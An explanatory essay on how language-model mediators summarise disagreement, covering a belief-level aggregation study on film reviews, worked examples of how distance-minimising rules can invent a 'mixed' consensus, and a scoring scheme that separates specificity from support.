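A model that reads conflicting opinions and summarizes them in one step has to decide what the group thinks while also making the text flow, so it may smooth over a conflict to produce a tidy paragraph. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) separates the two tasks. Using film reviews, a model first recorded whether each critic liked the plot, script, acting and so on. A formula combined these judgments, and then a model turned the result into prose.

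Using the formula to combine the reviews helped weak models most. The smallest Llama model's summaries scored 1.2 out of 10 for preserving disagreements when the model combined the reviews itself, and 6.4 when the formula combined them. Some stronger models did about as well without the formula. GPT-4.1 assigned the scores, but the researchers also read summaries for 50 films and saw a similar pattern.

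A mediator can combine people's judgments with a formula that picks the overall judgment closest to the individual ones. The main benefit is that people can inspect the formula, but it can also produce a middle position that nobody holds, depending on how it measures "closest". Suppose seven critics call a script "good" and three call it "bad". Count "mixed" as one step from either side, and "good" as two steps from "bad". Minimizing the total distance from the critics' judgments gives "good", which scores 6 against 10 for "mixed". Minimizing the total squared distance gives "mixed", which scores 10 against 12 for "good", although no critic chose it.

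| Overall judgment | Total distance from all ten critics | Distance from the unhappiest critic |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 6 | 2 |
| Mixed | 10 | 1 |
| Bad | 14 | 2 |

Minimizing the total distance gives the majority's view and leaves out the three dissenters. Minimizing the largest distance gives "mixed", although no critic thought the script was mixed, and would give the same result if the split were nine to one. A mediator that used the second rule would sound centrist because of the arithmetic, regardless of what its language model had learned from raters. Passing the actual count, seven to three, to the model that writes the summary would avoid both problems.

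### Scoring specificity separately

If developers train or select mediators only for support, they have no direct way to notice that a popular statement says nothing. Ravi and colleagues scored specificity apart from predicted support. A statement with no clear stance gets 0, a general direction gets 1, one specified detail gets 2, and several connected details get 3. They also scored whether the statement gave reasons (0 to 2) and whether it acknowledged other perspectives (0 or 1), and combined the scores for genuine attempts like this:

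- quality = (specificity / 3 + reasons / 2 + perspectives) / 3

Averaging the three scores can bring back the bias toward centrist-sounding statements. "Give small firms a year's notice of any change" specifies one detail but gives no reasons and mentions no other views, so it scores (2/3 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.22. "We need a balanced approach that respects both workers and employers" takes no clear position, but if the scorer counts it as acknowledging both perspectives, it scores (0 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.33, which is higher than the concrete proposal.

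A mediator could filter statements by specificity, setting aside those that commit the group to nothing and letting members vote on the rest. This is especially important if a reward model helps choose the candidates, since reward models can give vague statements higher scores. The filter shouldn't always require a detailed policy, though. A group may agree only that the minimum wage is too low, and a statement limited to that point is general but accurate.
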